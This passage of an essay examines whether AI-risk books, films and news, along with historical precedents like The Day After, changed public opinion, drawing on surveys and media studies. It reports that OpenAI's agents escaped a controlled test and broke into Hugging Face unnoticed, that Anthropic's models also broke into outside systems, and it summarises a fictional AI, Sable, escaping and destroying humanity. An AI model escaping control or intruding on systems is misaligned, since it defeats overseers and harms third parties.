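so the projection reaches unlimited ability within five years wherever it starts. A critic, Peter Johnson, complained that even "a sloth with an abacus" would get there. The AI Futures Project admitted that it had built this method quickly, but said it had relied more on another one, and that the accelerating trend was a real possibility for today's systems. Few people who watched a dramatisation will have heard about this exchange.

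FutureSearch, whose forecasters had contributed to the project but expected slower progress, wrote a year later that many of its specific predictions looked "scarily close" to reality. Their judgment is more credible because they had found the scenario far-fetched, but it doesn't show that the later, more frightening parts will come true.

Vice President JD Vance told the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat in May 2025 that he had also read the scenario. When Douthat asked whether the American government could pause if AI became too dangerous, Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause. *SE Gyges' response to AI 2027* cites this interview and argues that people have generally taken the scenario as a warning about competition with China, not about unsafe AI. One reader's answer can't prove that, and Vance may have held his view before reading the scenario. But his answer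 is close to what Holden Karnofsky had feared, that people would remember how powerful AI might become and forget why it would be hard to control.

Kokotajlo's team did not expect the public to respond much. It forecast that in 2027, when AI hackers would already exist in its story, only 4% of Americans would name AI when Gallup asked about the country's most important problem. The host of the YouTube channel AI Explained thought the team was underestimating how unhappy people would be about autonomous hackers. The break-in by OpenAI's models in July 2026 was an early and much milder test. People became alarmed, but very few voters named AI as their main reason for voting that November. The team was partly right, but one of its reasons was wrong, since it had expected companies to keep the scariest abilities secret. Its other reason, that the share of people naming an issue in Gallup's poll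 is hard to raise, has held up better. Just 1% had named climate change the month before the team wrote.

### If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies

Yudkowsky and Soares published their book in September 2025. They argue that developers grow AI systems instead of designing them, and so can't choose the goals a system ends up with. They tell a story about an AI called Sable, which escapes from its developer, acquires money and human helpers, and eventually destroys humanity. They also propose a treaty under which nobody could own more than eight of the most powerful AI chips of 2024 without international monitoring. Eight such chips fit in a single server, so the rule would affect many universities and ordinary businesses.

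The book reached the *New York Times* bestseller list, which a hardcover can do by selling several thousand copies in a week. Reviewers disagreed about it. The *Guardian*'s reviewer found the argument clear but the conclusion hard to accept, while the science writer Adam Becker complained in *The Atlantic* that the book lacked a scientific case based on evidence.

The only direct measurement of the effect of the book's message comes from Kestin and Soares's study of a Harvard lecture, where most of the audience was already worried. National polls can't detect a book's effect because its readership is too small. If 250,000 Americans read this one and all became newly worried, they would make up about 0.1% of adults.

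If the book had a large effect, it must have been through influential readers or through journalists who repeated its argument to people who hadn't read it. Five weeks after publication, the Future of Life Institute launched its statement against superintelligence. The timing suggests the book may have helped prompt the statement, but the institute had been campaigning since long before the book came out, and a statement with that many prominent signatories takes time to organise. A better test would be to send the book to a random half of a list of people willing to read it, and survey both halves some months later.

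### The AI Doc

*The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist* opened in American cinemas in late March 2026. Daniel Roher, who directed it with Charlie Tyrell, was about to become a father and wanted to know what kind of world his child would grow up in. He interviews people who expect extinction, people who expect AI to end disease and poverty, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. "Apocaloptimist" is an invented word for someone who takes both the catastrophe and the promise seriously.

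Nobody seems to have published a study of its audience. The closest evidence concerns another documentary about a slow, abstract danger, Al Gore's *An Inconvenient Truth* (2006). The psychologist Jessica Nolan found in 2010 that people who had just seen it knew more about climate change, were more concerned and more willing to cut their emissions. When she contacted some viewers a month later, that willingness had not necessarily led to action.

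In *The Al Gore Effect* (2011), the economist Grant Jacobsen compared purchases of voluntary carbon offsets near cinemas that showed *An Inconvenient Truth* with purchases further away. These offsets are payments meant to cancel out one's own emissions. In the two months after the film's release, purchases rose by about 50% within ten miles of such a cinema, relative to areas further away. At other times, people in both kinds of area bought offsets at similar rates, which makes it less likely that the cinemas were simply in more environmentally minded places. But Jacobsen found little sign that the new buyers bought again a year later.

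Someone could test *The AI Doc* in the same way, by comparing letters to Congress about AI from places that showed the film and places that did not. The comparison would be easy if congressional offices kept good records and shared them. It would not measure the film's effect on people who watched at home.

### What *The Day After* changed

The ABC network broadcast *The Day After* on 20 November 1983. In the film, nuclear weapons destroy Kansas City, and people in the nearby town of Lawrence face radiation sickness and the collapse of order. *Remember! It's Only a Movie!* (Overpeck, 2012) puts the audience at about 100 million, far more than had watched any other television film.

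Both sides of the nuclear debate expected the film to transform opinion. Campaigners for a "freeze", under which America and the Soviet Union would stop adding to their arsenals, organised viewing parties and candlelight vigils. The publisher of the conservative *National Review* predicted "ignorant public hysteria". Physicians for Social Responsibility, an antinuclear group, cleared its members' schedules for the next day so they could help distraught viewers, but the telephone hotlines received few calls.

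#### The surveys

Adams (1984), in *Before and After "The Day After"*, reports a national telephone survey of 510 people just before the broadcast and 418 just after it. This design leaves almost no time for other news to interfere. Support for a mutual freeze did not change, nor did views on how likely or how terrible a nuclear war would be. About 80% of Americans had supported a freeze in polls the year before. At that level, the standard error of the difference between the two samples is

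√(0.8 × 0.2 / 510 + 0.8 × 0.2 / 418) ≈ 2.6 percentage points,

so the survey could have missed a change of up to about 5 points, but not a mass conversion.

One answer did change after the broadcast. The share of people who declined to say whether President Reagan or Walter Mondale, a leading Democratic candidate, was more likely to preside over a nuclear war rose from 47% to 58%, a change much too large to be due to chance. Crossen, Smith and colleagues call this a "rally-round-the-flag" effect that helped Reagan in *Before and after The Day After* (1986), the published version of the study. Another possible explanation is that some of the people interviewed later that evening were reacting to Secretary of State George Shultz, who appeared on ABC directly after the film to say that American policy existed to prevent such a war.

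Same-day surveys miss effects that began earlier or took longer to appear. Schofield and Pavelchak (1989), in *Fallout From The Day After*, questioned the same people two weeks before the broadcast and again after it. People now thought more about nuclear war, rated their chances of surviving one lower and had less desire to survive it. They had less faith that anything they did could help prevent a war, but were more inclined to take part in antinuclear activities. Many of these changes also appeared in people who had not watched. Weeks of argument in the press had apparently caused much of the change, so comparing viewers with non-viewers would understate the effect of the film and the press debate combined.

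Fiske (1986), in *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War*, reviewed dozens of studies of the film. Study after study found no measurable effect on what policies people wanted. The clearest change was that nuclear war became more salient, and this faded within several weeks. Some people telephoned antinuclear groups, mainly for information, but no flood of calls or letters reached Congress or the White House. (Overpeck says the White House needed a day to count its calls. Several thousand calls would fit both descriptions when 100 million people had watched.)

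Trippenbach and colleagues cite *The Day After* as a film that mobilised the public, and say in a footnote that it affected opinion and policy on nuclear weapons. Their source is Schofield and Pavelchak, whose results suggest that the film made the issue more salient and strengthened people's intentions to act. The claim that it affected opinion on policy conflicts with most of the research Fiske reviewed.

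#### Why so little changed

The film had little room to change opinion, because most Americans already favoured a nuclear freeze. The same may be true of AI now that 86% of Americans support compulsory safety standards. Many viewers also interpreted the film in light of what they already believed. Overpeck describes two families interviewed on a television news programme. The Levys, who supported nuclear deterrence, dismissed the film as propaganda, while the Bartons, who wanted a freeze, hoped it would wake everyone else up. Neither family could point to a scene that supported its view.

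The film also didn't show people anything they could do. In Fiske's review, antinuclear activists differed from other Americans mainly in how often they thought about nuclear war and how strongly they believed that citizens could prevent it. Their opinions were only somewhat stronger than average. People in one local survey put the chance of nuclear war in their lifetime at one in three. Most Americans did not expect to survive a nuclear war, but hardly any of them even signed a petition.

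The Los Angeles Times reported that Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver who spoke to reporters about AP-NORC's September 2026 poll, brought up *The Terminator*, but his biggest concern about AI was losing his job to self-driving lorries. He said there was nothing he could do to control it, and a more frightening film would not change that.

Powell adds, in a University of Chicago master's thesis, that Americans' expectation of nuclear war had peaked in 1982 and was already falling when the film was shown. Anyone comparing polls from 1982 and 1984 might therefore have concluded that the film had calmed people down.

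#### An audience of one

Reagan watched the film at Camp David about a month before the public did. He wrote in his diary that it was "very effective & left me greatly depressed". Craig (2023), in *The Day After*, connects the film with a change in Reagan's policy towards the Soviet Union that made the world safer for a time. GBH's *Forty years after The Day After* (2023) reports that Craig thinks the film moved the public only slightly, so on his account its effect on Reagan mattered more than its effect on the other 100 million viewers.

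Reagan did become more conciliatory, and in 1987 he signed a treaty that eliminated a whole class of nuclear missiles. But he had disliked nuclear weapons for years, the Soviet Union had nearly mistaken a NATO exercise for an attack in November 1983, and Mikhail Gorbachev came to power in 1985. Overpeck finds no immediate change in policy, since Reagan still placed new missiles in Europe. Reagan seems to have concluded that America needed a missile shield sooner, which was not the freeze campaigners' aim. Like Vance after *AI 2027*, he could accept that the danger was real and still prefer a different remedy from the campaigners'.

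### The news of July to September 2026

News about AI in the summer of 2026 reached more people than any book or film on the subject has. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped from a controlled test and broke into Hugging Face, and neither company knew at first. Anthropic then disclosed that its models had also broken into outside systems. In September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning about extinction, and within days leaders of the AI companies were calling for a slower pace. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69% of respondents said they had followed news of these calls.

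A before-and-after comparison requires the same question both times, which rules out most of the polls that made headlines that month. Three questions qualify, and none is about extinction.

The share of people who told Reuters/Ipsos that AI was having a negative effect on society rose three points in September, to 39%, though this may have been chance. If the rise was real, and everyone who changed their mind was among the 69% who had followed the calls for a slowdown, the negative share in that group would have risen by about 4.3 points (3 / 0.69), a modest effect for news of this kind. Only 11% thought AI was having a positive effect, and The Straits Times reports that the rest were unsure or gave no answer, so about half the public still had no settled view.

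The Quinnipiac University Poll asked whether AI would do more good or more harm in people's daily lives. In late September 53% expected more harm, which Quinnipiac describes as little changed since March. The March results came out only days after *The AI Doc* opened, so neither the film nor the summer's news seems to have had a large and lasting effect on the answers.

The biggest change was in worry about jobs. Each year Gallup asks American workers whether they worry that technology will make their job obsolete. Saad (2026), in *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*, reports that 27% did, up seven points in a year. A rise that large would rarely happen by chance, even if each poll had reached only 500 workers. But Gallup usually conducts this survey in August, before the September warnings, and fear of losing a job to technology is different from fear of being killed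 by it. The figure had also risen seven points between 2021 and 2023, when ChatGPT appeared.

These questions may be a poor way to detect a change in fear of extinction. YouGov reported in September that concerns about AI were rising quickly, so answers to other questions may have changed more. But in March, before the summer's events, a majority already expected AI to do more harm than good, so the repeated questions don't support the idea that the public was content with AI until the summer.

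### Who supplies the news

Most people learned about the break-in and the warnings from journalists, who decided which parts to stress and whom to quote. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) examines how news outlets in 27 countries covered the dangers of AI. Journalists wrote most about societal risks, followed by legal and rights-related risks, harmful content, and effects on how people think. Existential risk came fifth of six, ahead of environmental damage. This ranking is evidence against some critics' belief that extinction was crowding out every other danger in the press. But the study measured how often each kind of risk appeared, and one front-page story about extinction may matter more than 20 short items about privacy.

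*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) compares news coverage in six countries: the United States, Britain, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa. The researchers compared the number of articles about each kind of risk in each country with the number they would expect if the country made no difference. Coverage varied by country for every kind of risk except privacy and security. Within the United States, left-leaning and right-leaning outlets stressed different risks and described them in politicised language. American readers could therefore have learned to think of AI risk in partisan terms well before the 2026 campaign. Both studies came out before the events of that summer, when extinction probably took up a larger share of the news.

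Some critics say the coverage is sensational. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan read more than 50 articles from major outlets for *Eighteen Pitfalls to Beware of in AI Journalism* (2022). They criticized pictures of humanoid robots in stories about ordinary software, and language that made programs sound like people with intentions. They also found that reporters repeated company claims without checking them. They were looking for mistakes, so their sample can't show how common those mistakes are.

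Better evidence about industry influence comes from *An Industry-Led Debate* (2018), in which Scott Brennen, Philip Howard and Rasmus Kleis Nielsen analysed 760 articles from six British news outlets. Nearly 60% were about the industry's products, initiatives or announcements. A third of the people and organisations quoted came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities. The study was published four years before ChatGPT, when the usual worry was that companies were making AI sound too good. Journalists may rely on company sources just as much now that some of the same companies are warning about AI, and critics who regard those warnings as hype will think reporters are as gullible as before.

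In the summer of 2026, an outlet that refused to rely on industry sources would have had almost nothing to print. Only OpenAI had full records of what its agents had done, and only the companies' leaders could say whether they wanted to slow down. Outlets could still have asked independent researchers what the incident meant, and told readers which claims nobody outside OpenAI had checked.

### Campaigns, events or the companies' own words

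The break-in probably best explains why the danger began to seem believable. It gave people an example, and in Engagious's dial tests in August, an account of it reached conservatives whom the opinions of AI executives had not. The insiders' warnings better explain the attention in September. Most people in the August tests had not heard of the break-in, although it was weeks old, but a majority of the country followed news of the calls for a slowdown almost at once.

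Campaigns are the weakest explanation for a sudden change, because campaigners had been saying the same things for years, but they may have had a slower influence. When journalists had to explain what had happened at Hugging Face, they could use an existing argument about loss of control, which many of their readers had already met in some form. Something similar happened with nuclear power. *The China Syndrome*, a thriller about an accident at a nuclear plant, opened less than two weeks before the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, and Overpeck notes that the film became part of the protests that followed. The accident would have frightened people without the film, but audiences had just seen a similar story.

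The three explanations are also hard to tell apart. People learned about the break-in largely from OpenAI's own disclosures. Coxon was a company insider until he resigned, then became something like a campaigner. Executives called for a slower pace partly because of the incidents, and their calls led the press to mention the incidents again.

Even if pollsters had asked the right question every day, they would have seen only the combined effect of the causes. In an invented example, reading about the break-in raises concern by 4 points, reading a warning from a company's head raises it by 2, and reading both raises it by 10. The extra 4 points arise because the warning makes the incident seem more serious and the incident makes the warning more credible. No calculation can divide those 4 points between the two, and someone who saw only the total of 10 could not tell that the combination mattered.

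In an experiment, researchers could randomly assign people to read about the incident, a warning, both or neither, and then compare the four groups. By autumn 2026 they would have struggled to find Americans who had heard of neither. So they would do better to run the experiment in a country where the story had received little coverage, or to prepare the survey in advance and start it within hours of the next incident.
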